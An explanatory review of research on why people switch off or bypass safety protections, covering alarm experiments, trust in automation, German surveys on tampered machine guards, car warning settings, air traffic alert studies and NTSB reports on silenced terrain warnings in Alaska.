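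Students' tracking while the aid was silent contradicted Meyer's rule. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Their tracking during the silences was still worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses, by contrast, didn't reduce compliance, since students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its few alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

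Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage overall than misses. The evidence for this is good on the gauge task but weaker on the joystick task, where the difference between the two faulty aids could have been due to chance. Each group also had only about eight students. A bigger problem is that one group heard 72 alerts and the other heard eight. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra interruptions may have disrupted the students whether or not they distrusted the aid, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distrust from the effect of being interrupted.

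Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed most of that difference. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image in the aided blocks, a red or green cue indicated whether to expect the digit, and afterwards the students learned whether they had been right. The green cue replaced the silence of an ordinary alarm, so its errors were as easy to notice as those of the red cue.

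The asymmetry remained: students complied with the red cue about as much whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time, but when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they gave no weight to the green one, even though it was right 90% of the time. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence at any sign of unreliability. If that holds outside the laboratory, frequent false alarms may lead operators to keep watching for problems themselves when the alarm is silent, rather than make them complacent. The alarm would then add little except noise, and turning it off would seem to have no downside.

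In both versions of the task, the students would have done better by following the cues blindly than they did by combining the cues with their own judgement. They underused a good aid that they had no way to disable.

Other results complicate the claim that false alarms are worse than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses greatly reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored both high- and low-reliability warning cues. The same paper cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance changed little with the false-alarm rate. In one of them, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the warning suffered less when it missed a hazard.

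### The 70% threshold

In a 2007 synthesis of such experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without a diagnostic aid when its reliability is below about 70%. An operator who switches off such an aid may be improving the system's performance, so calling this disuse would be unfair to the operator, even though the term is technically correct.

The gauge experiment gives a rough check, because both of its faulty aids were right in 48 of 80 trials (60%) and so should have been worse than no aid. The aid prone to false alarms was worse than no aid. The aid prone to misses was not detectably worse on either gauge measure, although the groups were so small that a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Two aids with the same reliability therefore had different effects, which a single percentage can't describe.

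The percentage is even less useful when hazards are rare. The detector in the earlier calculation was right 99% of the time, although nearly all its alarms were false. If one operation in 10,000 involved a hazard, a broken alarm that never sounded would be right 99.99% of the time. Wickens and Dixon's threshold makes sense for laboratory tasks in which hazards are common, but a manufacturer who applied it to a machine guard could meet it with a useless device.

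The FAA, the US aviation regulator, faced a similar problem when it searched the same literature for an acceptable accuracy for its Conflict Probe, an air-traffic tool that detects conflicts between aircraft. The tool's calculated accuracy could be very high or very low, depending on the method of analysis.

### Trust after a fault

In the alarm experiments, the aid stayed on and the researchers measured how people responded to it. Lee and Moray came closer to studying switching off in their simulations of a pasteurisation plant, published in 1992 and 1994, because participants could move the plant's controllers between automatic and manual. The work formed part of Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which describes four experiments.

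In the first experiment, a fault continued to affect trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. The second related people's ratings of trust and self-confidence to their use of three automatic controllers. The ratings, together with each person's bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. In the third, the same relationship held with different faults, and the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, people watched the automation more often when they distrusted it, much as the students with false alarms seem to have kept watching their gauge.

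Small faults could greatly reduce trust even when they did not harm the plant's performance, and each further increase in fault size reduced trust by less. A designer who removes the worst faults but leaves many trivial ones may therefore regain less trust than the improvement warrants.

These are strong relationships, but some of the fit comes from the individual biases, which describe a person's tendency to prefer one mode without explaining it. Muir and Moray found the same general pattern in a 1996 study of a simulated plant, where operators used automation they trusted and chose manual control over automation they distrusted. They also concluded that trust begins with faith. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, which conflicts with Muir and Moray's account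 of how trust develops but does not contradict the link between trust and use.

Participants in the plant simulations sometimes used unreliable automation despite distrusting it, when conditions such as a fault became too difficult to manage by hand. Operators do not need a safety layer to manage their work in this way, so an operator who has turned one off may never have to turn it back on to do the job.

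### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

People can also reject automation that is plainly better than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. The tasks were to predict how well business students had done from their applications, and how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the actual results, some saw the same comparison for a person's forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. In most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant.

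The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing a person err did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human forecasts.

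Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

The confidence ratings may explain this. Participants in the first study who had seen neither set of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49, about the same as their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, a preference that resembles the individual biases in the plant simulations.

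One study also came close to changing only participants' self-confidence. Some participants earned their bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the 5 percentiles that others had to meet. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants paid in other ways, but about equally confident in the model, and fewer of them chose the model. This is good evidence that people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves. It also implies that an operator might stop using an aid because the job has come to seem easy, even if the aid has not changed.

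*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and favour them less after seeing them make mistakes, as the confidence ratings suggest. Preferences also depend on the subject, and Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

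A more recent experiment found a milder reaction to errors by generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool attempt to draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. They bid less after seeing more errors, but were still willing to pay for the tool after five. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

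In that study, as in those of Dietvorst and colleagues, the automation performed the task itself, and none of them measured whether people would remove a safety layer. A driving-simulator study, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), counted how often 29 drivers engaged adaptive cruise control. Neither complicated traffic nor a distracting task significantly changed the number. But the study didn't vary the system's reliability, and cruise control isn't a safety layer in the sense used here either.

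### Small stakes and frequent hazards

The gauge failed in half of the trials, and half of the blurred images contained the digit. Few workplaces have hazards that often. The most trustworthy red cue in the blurred-image experiment was right 95% of the time, which implies that it detected about 89% of the targets and gave a false alarm on about 5% of the other images. If one operation in 10,000 were hazardous, the same detector would be right about once in 527 alarms. The lowest rate Bliss and colleagues tested was one true alarm in four. These experiments don't show whether people would still answer a few alarms when only one in 500 is true, or give up and try to turn the alarm off, which is the most important question for real safety layers.

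The stakes were small as well. The students with the gauge earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, those with the blurred images earned lottery tickets, and none of them risked injury. Real danger might make people more careful, but workplace pressures, such as a late order or an annoyed supervisor, might make them less careful. Operators at work could therefore neglect alarms either less or more than these students did.

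Slow or missing responses may also be a poor guide to whether people would switch an alarm off, because switching it off silences every later alarm too. Perhaps the students who answered all the alarms or none would use an off switch. Or perhaps the matchers would, since an alarm they mostly ignore is mainly a nuisance to them. Repeating the experiment with a switch on the alarm would be an easy way to find out.

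This evidence best supports the account based on false alarms. People answer an alarm less often, or more slowly, when a smaller share of its alerts are true, and changing the share of hazards it misses has little effect on their compliance. The results also suggest that operators barely notice an improvement in the detection rate, as the theory predicted. False alarms also make people trust the alarm's silence less, which the theory did not predict.

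The plant simulations and the forecasting studies used very different tasks, and both support the idea that people compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence. The evidence for a sudden switch at a threshold is weaker. People switched suddenly when they chose between whole modes of control, but the students with alarms mostly gave graded responses, as did the bidders for the AI tool. A threshold might apply to the choice of settings but not to individual responses. That would reconcile the findings, but it would not confirm the theory for safety layers.

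These experiments barely tested the cost-benefit account, because nobody could be hurt and hardly anybody could save much effort. Probability matching counts against a simple version of the account, since a person who weighed costs and benefits correctly would treat equally unreliable alarms alike. The experiments did not test drift, which requires a crew, a history and months of pressure, because participants worked briefly at an unfamiliar task with no colleagues to copy.

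Of the three motives, distrust has by far the strongest evidence. In the gauge experiment, it is hard to separate from weariness because the less trustworthy aid was also the noisier one. The alarm experiments hardly test trust in the guarded system. To study that, researchers would have to keep the alarm's accuracy fixed and vary how dependable the guarded system seemed, but the gauge failed equally often for everyone.

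## Surveys and counts of disabled protections at work

The students in the alarm experiments could not turn the alarm off, but machinists can often bypass the protective devices on their machines. In 2003, Germany's statutory accident insurers began a project to find out how often they do. The insurers' inspectors kept reporting severe injuries on machines with bypassed devices, but the accident statistics had no code for bypassing, so nobody knew how common it was.

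Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machines"), set out to estimate how widespread tampering was and explain why it happened. They decided against a full count because the metalworking trades alone had about 133,000 insured firms, and visiting them all would have tied up the inspectors for years. A count would also have required firms to show inspectors their machines as they normally ran them. Instead, the researchers used two questionnaires, one on people's general impressions and the other on particular machines whose protective devices inspectors had found bypassed.

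### The 37% estimate

The general questionnaire went mainly to people at the insurers' training centres, and 940 copies came back. According to the report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, about 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists. The rest were shop-floor workers and managers on the courses, so DGUV's press release overstates the number of experts when it refers to "around 1,000 experts".

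The study's best-known figure, just under 37%, is the sum of two average estimates. Respondents estimated what percentage of protective devices on machines were permanently bypassed, and then what percentage were temporarily bypassed. Their answers averaged 14.1% and 22.7%. The questions, which DGUV reprints in an appendix, were about protective devices, so the press release wrongly applied the figure to "all stationary industrial machines".

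The percentage of protective devices bypassed can be very different from the percentage of machines affected, because a machine may have several devices. If a workshop has ten machines with four devices each, and one device on every machine is bypassed, then 25% of the devices are bypassed but 100% of the machines are affected. If instead nine machines have one working device each and the tenth has six bypassed ones, 40% of the devices are bypassed but only 10% of the machines are affected. Converting one percentage into the other requires knowing how the bypassed devices are distributed among the machines.

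Respondents disagreed widely. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 14.5 points for permanent bypasses and 20 points for temporary ones, about as large as the averages. Company safety specialists put the total at 32%, and inspectors put it at 38%. Either group could be nearer the truth. Inspectors see many firms but visit each one briefly, while a company's specialist knows its machines well but may be reluctant to admit that a third of the devices are bypassed. With 940 answers, the average opinion is known to within a couple of percentage points, but a large sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the aim as "a rough estimate", which also fairly describes the result.

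The questionnaire also asked why people bypass protective devices. Respondents could answer in their own words, and the researchers sorted 1,605 reasons into categories.

| Reason | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time, working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or targets | 226 | 14% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or device | 177 | 11% |
| Making particular operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
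| Making the work simpler | 122 | 8% |
| Higher output | 118 | 7% |
| Ignorance of the danger, lack of reflection | 99 | 6% |
| Disregarding or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

Saving time, pressure and output make up 43% of the answers. No category covers devices that stop the machine without cause, although false alarms were the best-supported explanation in the laboratory. This pattern is unsurprising for interlocks and fits the cost-benefit account. But most respondents were explaining other people's behaviour, and the report calls their answers "implicit theories", meaning unexamined beliefs.

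### At the bypassed machines

Inspectors completed the second questionnaire when they found a bypassed device on a routine visit, or when someone at the firm pointed one out. They described 202 cases, mostly on machining centres, presses and computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so outdated equipment doesn't explain the problem.

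Operators were meant to answer part of this questionnaire. Faster work or higher output came up in about a quarter of the answers on the benefit of the bypass, and a better view of the work came up in roughly as many. These answers are more direct evidence than the general impressions, but not all are first-hand. Inspectors filled in only 31% of the questionnaires on site, and they were instructed on the form to give their own assessment if they couldn't question the operator.

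The bypass took about 12 minutes on average, close to the ten minutes assumed in the printing-press example, so someone who used the machine every day would soon recover the time. In about three-quarters of cases, nobody had to make or buy anything for it. A few bypasses took up to three hours, which suggests that some people expected to gain a lot.

Many operators had no safe way to do the work. Of 100 machines bypassed for automatic running, 60 had no safe provision for the manual work operators needed to do. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines bypassed for set-up and other special modes. (An earlier chapter of the report puts the share without a safe provision at only 30–40% and doesn't explain the difference.) None of the three motives quite fits these operators. They may think the device is reliable, find it no trouble the rest of the time and consider the machine dangerous, but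 still have to bypass the device to get the job done, so training them to respect the guard would achieve little.

Other operators saw no need for protection. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger of the bypass at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe at the machine, and almost a third regarded the protective device as harassment and said they didn't need one. These answers are the study's closest evidence for the third motive, trust in the guarded system, though the operators may have been trusting their own skill.

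Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, conclude that the operators underestimated the danger, which assumes that the inspectors judged it correctly. Inspectors hear about injuries, and operators mostly experience shifts on which nothing happens, so both have a skewed sample. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, which supports the inspectors' view, although the bypassing didn't necessarily cause them all. The report's psychologists suggest that months of uneventful work persuade operators that a bypassed machine is harmless. The operators who bypassed the devices may also have been the ones who worried least to begin with. A survey that questions people only once can't show whether the lack of worry or the bypassing came first.

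Operators often left a bypass in place after the reason for it had passed. In 69% of cases, a bypass made for a particular task stayed in place during automatic running, although respondents thought 90% of the bypasses would be quick to undo. Both drift and the threshold model predict this, since in both a protection tends to stay off once it is off. However, the way the inspectors found their cases exaggerates the pattern, because an inspector is much more likely to come across a bypass that has been there for months than one that lasts ten minutes.

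Some operators also appear to have learned from others that bypassing was the norm. According to about 14% of answers, operators were expected to bypass the device, and according to 10%, there was strong pressure from colleagues. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the firm how to bypass it, and in ten the machine had arrived with the means to do so. An operator who learns a bypass from the manufacturer could reasonably take it for normal practice.

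### The second German survey and management tolerance

DGUV's research institute studied the subject again between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals. The institute found them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertisements, so the sample consists of people interested enough to respond.

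On average, respondents to this survey thought that operators temporarily bypassed the safeguards on 17.2% of machines and permanently bypassed them on 10%, a total of 27.2%. This total is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which was for devices and came from metalworking rather than industry as a whole. In the wood and metal trades, the closest match, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines. Asked directly about the trend, 57% of respondents said that fewer machines were bypassed than ten years before, and 18.5% said more. These answers are better evidence of a decline than the difference between the two totals, although they depend on people's memories.

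About 45% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors with interlocks, while 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. Light barriers are also harder to bypass, according to the 2006 report, so the effort required may also explain part of the difference.

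Just over half of the survey's respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass, and only 17% could say definitely that there had been no such case. DGUV compared the two groups, treating a superior's awareness as tolerance.

| | Managers tolerated bypassing | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines bypassed, temporarily or permanently | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines bypassed permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
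| Accident caused by a bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The link between tolerance and accidents is probably real but weaker than the table suggests. A manager who first learned of a bypass because it had injured someone may have been counted as tolerating it, so the accident would have produced the apparent tolerance. Some respondents also looked after several companies, and the more companies they knew, the more likely they were to have heard of both a manager who knew about a bypass and an accident. These problems less easily explain why permanent bypasses were nearly twice as common where managers tolerated them. Workers who hide a bypass from their supervisor have to undo it before the supervisor walks past, so it makes sense that permanent bypasses would depend most on tolerance.

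Managers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of the 2006 cases, and in over 70% according to the operators alone. Small and medium-sized firms were more tolerant than large ones. In the newer survey, respondents from firms with fewer than 50 workers estimated that 37.1% of machines had bypassed protections, compared with 23.1% in firms with 250 or more. When managers tolerate a bypass, it is harder to tell why the operator did it. An operator whose supervisor praises the output and ignores the open guard may be tired of the guard, but is also doing what the firm seems to want.

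This survey is often cited alongside a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassing, which doesn't appear in its published results. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes the figure to the survey. But the survey asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so its answers can't give an annual total. The figure is also older than the survey. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites an earlier publication by Apfeld for more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008. This number may also be an estimate, because the accident statistics had no code for bypassing when the insurers began their research. It is best taken as an indication of the scale in 2008, not in a typical year now.

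The same 2020 paper mentions a survey of 300 Swiss companies, half of which had bypassed devices. This percentage is higher than the German ones, but it is a percentage of companies, and a company is included even if it bypassed only one machine among hundreds. The paper also summarises a review that found 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard. The most common reasons in the literature included tasks that are impossible with the safeguard working, poor visibility and higher productivity, as in the German studies. They also included unreliable guards and protective devices, so distrust does occur in workshops, even though too few German respondents mentioned it for it to have its own category.

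### Cars at the dealership

Researchers have checked the settings of cars brought in for service to see which safety systems drivers leave on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has used this method since 2015. Its first count covered Hondas, and IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that only a third of them had lane departure warning turned on, while all but one had forward collision warning turned on. Most of the drivers had kept one warning and rejected the other, so a dislike of technology alone can't explain their choices.

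In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) repeated the exercise at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. They examined 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers and included only systems that keep their setting when the driver restarts the car.

| System | Vehicles checked | Turned on |
|---|---|---|
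| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
| Speed warning, visual or visual with sound | 1,214 | 70% |
| Speed warning, audible | 763 | 14% |

Few cars appear in the first row because manufacturers have mostly removed the option to turn off emergency braking, or made it come back on at the next start. The 93% therefore applies only to the minority of cars in which drivers could still keep it off.

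Use of lane systems had risen from 51% in a similar IIHS count in 2016. Part of the rise comes from the choice of cars, since Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers nearly all kept the system on, made up about two-thirds of the new sample. But use also rose within each of three makes, Ford, Honda and Volvo. The systems had changed too. The share of cars that could steer or brake gently to stay in the lane, rather than only give a warning, rose from under half in 2016 to 99% by 2023.

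Cox and colleagues cite surveys in which annoyance was a main reason for turning warnings off. A lane warning sounds whenever a driver crosses the line without signalling, so it is a nuisance alarm for the many drivers who do this deliberately. Collision warnings sound much less often in normal driving.

In a large field study that Cox and colleagues describe, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep for warnings preferred the vibration by nine to one. Lane warnings were on twice as much in that car as in another that could only beep. A vibration is no more accurate than a beep triggered by the same detector, so distrust can't easily explain the preference. This is good evidence that drivers turn warnings off because they are tired of being interrupted, although the two cars may have differed in other ways. The comparison also comes close to the test proposed earlier for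 the cost-benefit account.

Lane systems that drivers controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Going through the menu takes a few seconds and only has to be done once, so a driver who hates the warning should be willing to do it. Some drivers who turn a warning off must therefore be only mildly annoyed by it.

The data only weakly support the prediction that the heaviest users are the most likely to disable a protection. The lane system was 2% less likely to be on for every 10,000 miles on the odometer, but 2% more likely to be on for each year of the car's age. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year, the two effects would almost cancel out. If drivers gradually lose patience with the warning, either the effect is small or most of it happens early.

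Only 14% of drivers had audible speed warnings on, but many of the rest probably never turned them on, rather than turning them off. According to a 2017 Mazda owner's manual, the factory setting displays the speed limit but leaves the warnings off. If that applied to all the Mazdas in the study, it would help explain why only 22% had the visual warning on and 2% the audible one. Hyundai, Kia and Volvo drivers were much more likely to have the audible warning on. A count of settings shows how many people are unprotected at that moment, but not whether they rejected the protection or never encountered it.

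Drivers' stated intentions are also a poor guide to these numbers. In a survey by two of the same researchers, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on. Some of the gap between 60% and 14% must come from factory settings, and some may come from drivers who like the idea of the warning more than the sound. Drivers who used the audible warning were more likely than those who used only the visual one to set it to allow 10 miles per hour or more over the limit.

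Turning lane warnings off probably leads to some injuries. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant types, a smaller benefit than earlier studies had found. Cicchino, the researcher, estimated that the result would have matched those studies if drivers had always kept the system on. As a rough check, if half the drivers had it off and were otherwise similar, an 11% reduction across all the cars would mean about 22% among those using it. Even drivers who leave the warning on don't always benefit, because they have to respond to it. In 34% of 631 lane-drift crashes that IIHS examined, the driver was physically incapacitated.

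### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The car counts show that people turn off warnings that annoy them, but not whether people who leave a warning on stop responding to it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. They studied a system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Some accounts of mid-air collisions had partly blamed the effect, so there was reason to expect it.

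Researchers examined radar records of nearly 500 alerts at five control facilities. They judged from the tracks whether each alert was true, whether the aircraft then changed course, and how long this took. A little under half of the alerts were false. There was little sign that false alerts made controllers less responsive. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones and no slower to respond.

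Unlike the controllers, most students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues answered only about half of their alarms when half were true. Controllers who did the same would have left about half of the real conflicts to the pilots. One difference is that a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people, while the students lost very little by missing an alarm. Controllers can also check an alert in seconds on their radar display, or see the conflict there before the alert sounds. If they had already decided to turn an aircraft, how often the alert had been false would hardly matter. The radar tracks don't show what prompted a turn.

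The study doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect in general. It compared false-alarm rates at only five facilities, so only a fairly strong relationship would be detectable. Wickens and colleagues also say that research in health care and systems monitoring has found that false alarms cause people to neglect true ones. Hospital staff and controllers are both responsible for people's lives, so high stakes can't be the whole explanation. The ease of checking an alert may matter more, but the professions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

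Controllers elsewhere get much worse alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at American centres handling aircraft en route. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so using it as evidence that nuisance alerts cause controllers not to respond would be circular. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) used expert reviewers instead, who judged all but two of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false. That is a far lower share of true alerts than any Bliss and colleagues tested. An airspace like this would be a much harsher test of the cry-wolf effect than the facilities Wickens and colleagues studied, but with only two true alerts in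 11 months, researchers would need decades of records to measure how often controllers missed one.

### Estimates, counts and logs

The German figures for temporary bypasses can't be compared with the percentages from the dealerships. If a machinist bypasses a guard for ten minutes in every eight-hour shift, a safety specialist who knows about it would include the guard among those "temporarily" bypassed, but an inspector arriving at a random moment would find it bypassed on about one visit in 48. The specialist's estimate would be far higher than the inspector's count, though both would be right. Inspectors could use unannounced visits to check only the estimates for permanent bypasses, which were 14% of devices in 2006 and 10% of machines in the newer survey.

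Announced visits would be of little use. If operators can quickly undo nine out of ten bypasses, many machines will be in order by the time the inspector reaches them. The dealership count is more trustworthy because drivers have no reason to hide their settings from a mechanic. It still misses some temporary bypasses, because certain Mazdas have a button that turns off the lane system until the next start, and the observers recorded only the lasting setting in the menu. Excluding those cars changes the overall result only from 87% to 85%.

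A log records continuously, so it can capture short bypasses, and it doesn't depend on who visits. Cox and colleagues note that crash recorders in Hondas showed nearly the same rates of use just before a crash as the 2016 count had found at dealerships. About twice as many cars had collision warning or emergency braking on as had lane systems on. Because drivers who crash and drivers who bring their cars in for service are different groups, the agreement suggests that neither method is badly wrong about which warnings people turn off.

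Whether an override shows poor judgement depends on the operator's reasons. When a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning from the hospital's software, the log records an override, but the doctor may have known the risk and chosen the drug because the alternatives were worse. Reviewers need to examine the patient's case to tell whether the override was appropriate. The researchers in the radar study could similarly use the aircraft's tracks to work out which alerts deserved a response, which they couldn't have done from a bare log of alerts.

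A machine's log may not show that a guard was bypassed. Most of the bypasses in the 2006 cases worked by making a door switch indicate that the door was closed, so the control system would have detected no fault and logged the guard as in use throughout.

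## Accident reports: protections switched off or overridden before the danger came

After a Cessna flew into the ground near Saint Mary's, Alaska, in November 2013, investigators recovered data from its terrain warning system. The terrain alerts had been inhibited for 9,277 of the system's 12,206 operating hours (76%), according to *Collision with Terrain* (2017), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

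That record covers one aircraft and doesn't explain why pilots kept the alerts off. Investigators can sometimes find out why, because they interview the people involved and reconstruct the last minutes second by second. In the four cases below, someone made a protection ineffective before any sign of danger.

### Terrain warnings in Alaska

A terrain awareness and warning system compares an aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns the pilot of high terrain, by voice ("pull up") and with a light or a red flag on a screen. Small commercial aircraft in Alaska carried a class of system that, in cruising flight, gave alerts below 700 feet above the ground, although federal rules allowed these aircraft to cruise at 500 feet by day. When low cloud kept pilots between those two heights, they heard nuisance alarms about ground they could plainly see, and they could silence the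 alarms with a switch in the cockpit.

On 25 June 2015, a floatplane run by the tour company Promech Air was taking eight cruise-ship passengers back to Ketchikan from a sightseeing trip. The usual route passes two similar-looking mountains before turning west. In rain and low cloud, the pilot turned after the first mountain and flew into the second, killing everyone on board. The flight computer, the switch in the wreckage and a passenger's photograph from the flight all show that the terrain alerts were off, which is unusually good evidence.

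The NTSB concluded that the pilot had either disabled the alerts himself or failed to check that they were on. Other Promech pilots told investigators that they sometimes switched the alerts off because flying tours near high ground and landing on water often set off nuisance alerts.

The switch silenced the spoken warnings and removed the red flag, but the pilot still had a moving map and a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead. Promech's president called the system a primary tool for avoiding terrain, and pilots praised the display. Most operators of turbine aircraft in the area had received the equipment free from a federal programme. In a survey connected with that programme, operators in Southeast Alaska named terrain awareness as the most important safety benefit they expected. The pilots evidently valued the display but silenced the warnings, a distinction between parts of a system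 that Lee and See call functional specificity. However, a pilot searching for landmarks through a wet windscreen may not look at the map, and would still have heard a spoken warning.

After his early turn, the pilot flew almost straight and level towards the mountain for about 30 seconds. A passenger's photograph taken 28 seconds before impact shows cloud partly hiding the treetops, and another taken about seven seconds later shows cloud hiding most of the terrain. The pilot pulled up hard two seconds before impact.

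The NTSB blamed the pilot's decision to continue into cloud and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. Its statement of probable cause doesn't mention the switch, which seems fair because the pilot had other reasons to continue. His passengers were late for their ship, and he was following more experienced pilots who had taken the same route. A warning might have made him turn back, but nobody can show that it would have.

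The second accident happened near Togiak on 2 October 2016 and killed two pilots and their only passenger. Hageland Aviation operated the flight, and had also operated the Cessna that crashed near Saint Mary's. According to the NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018), the crew probably cruised between 500 and 700 feet above the ground, then climbed as they approached a ridge, and hit it at an elevation of about 2,300 feet.

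The evidence about the switch is indirect in this case. The crash destroyed the memory chip that would have recorded its setting. Investigators found the switch in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact could have moved it. The NTSB still concluded that the alerts were probably off for most or all of the flight, because the crew would otherwise have heard them almost continuously and because Hageland's pilots routinely turned them off. The crew of another Hageland aircraft, which left two minutes later and at first followed a similar route, had turned off their alerts that day. They saw cloud ahead and went around the high ground. A similar detour would have added less than five minutes to the first crew's flight.

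The manufacturer of the warning system simulated the Togiak flight with the alerts on. The crew would have heard a caution 46 seconds before the collision and repeated instructions to pull up from 36 seconds before it. The NTSB judged that this was enough time to escape. These timings depend on an assumed flight path, because the aircraft's last recorded position was about four minutes before the crash.

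The same simulation produced continuous "pull up" warnings for most of the flight before the final climb, when nothing was wrong. A crew that left the alerts on would have heard that instruction for many minutes before they needed to follow it, and it is hard to say how quickly they would then have responded. The 36 seconds would have been most useful to a crew that silenced the alerts in clear air and turned them back on before entering cloud.

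Hageland's managers expected pilots to do roughly this. The company had no written policy on the switch, but its chief pilot said crews could use it when they could see there was no chance of hitting the ground. Under the manufacturer's stricter guidance, the switch was for airports missing from the system's database, and pilots were supposed to leave the alerts on in normal operations.

At the investigative hearing, the chief pilot said that there was nothing inherently unsafe about flying at 500 feet, that hundreds of other operators had the same minimum, and that the fault lay in a mismatch between the equipment's certification and the flying rules. She was right about the mismatch, which Parasuraman and Riley would call "abuse" because it began with the people who specified the automation, not with pilots. The NTSB replied that in such accidents the crews could see the terrain at first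 and hit it later, after visibility had worsened, with the alerts still off.

The alerts stayed off until somebody pressed the switch again. One Hageland pilot turned them back on during the approach checks and another after landing. The safety pilot on the second aircraft could not recall when her crew had done so. A pilot who examined others for the company thought she might have boarded an aircraft and found the alerts already off. If so, she would have had to notice that someone else had turned them off before she could turn them back on.

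A white lamp showed that the alerts were off, and the chief pilot said the lamp was very difficult to ignore. The NTSB suggested that pilots who used the switch often might come to see the lamp as a nuisance too and stop looking at it. The crew died on their third flight of the day, and Hageland required a self-test only before the first. The manufacturer recommended the test, which included checking the switch, before every flight.

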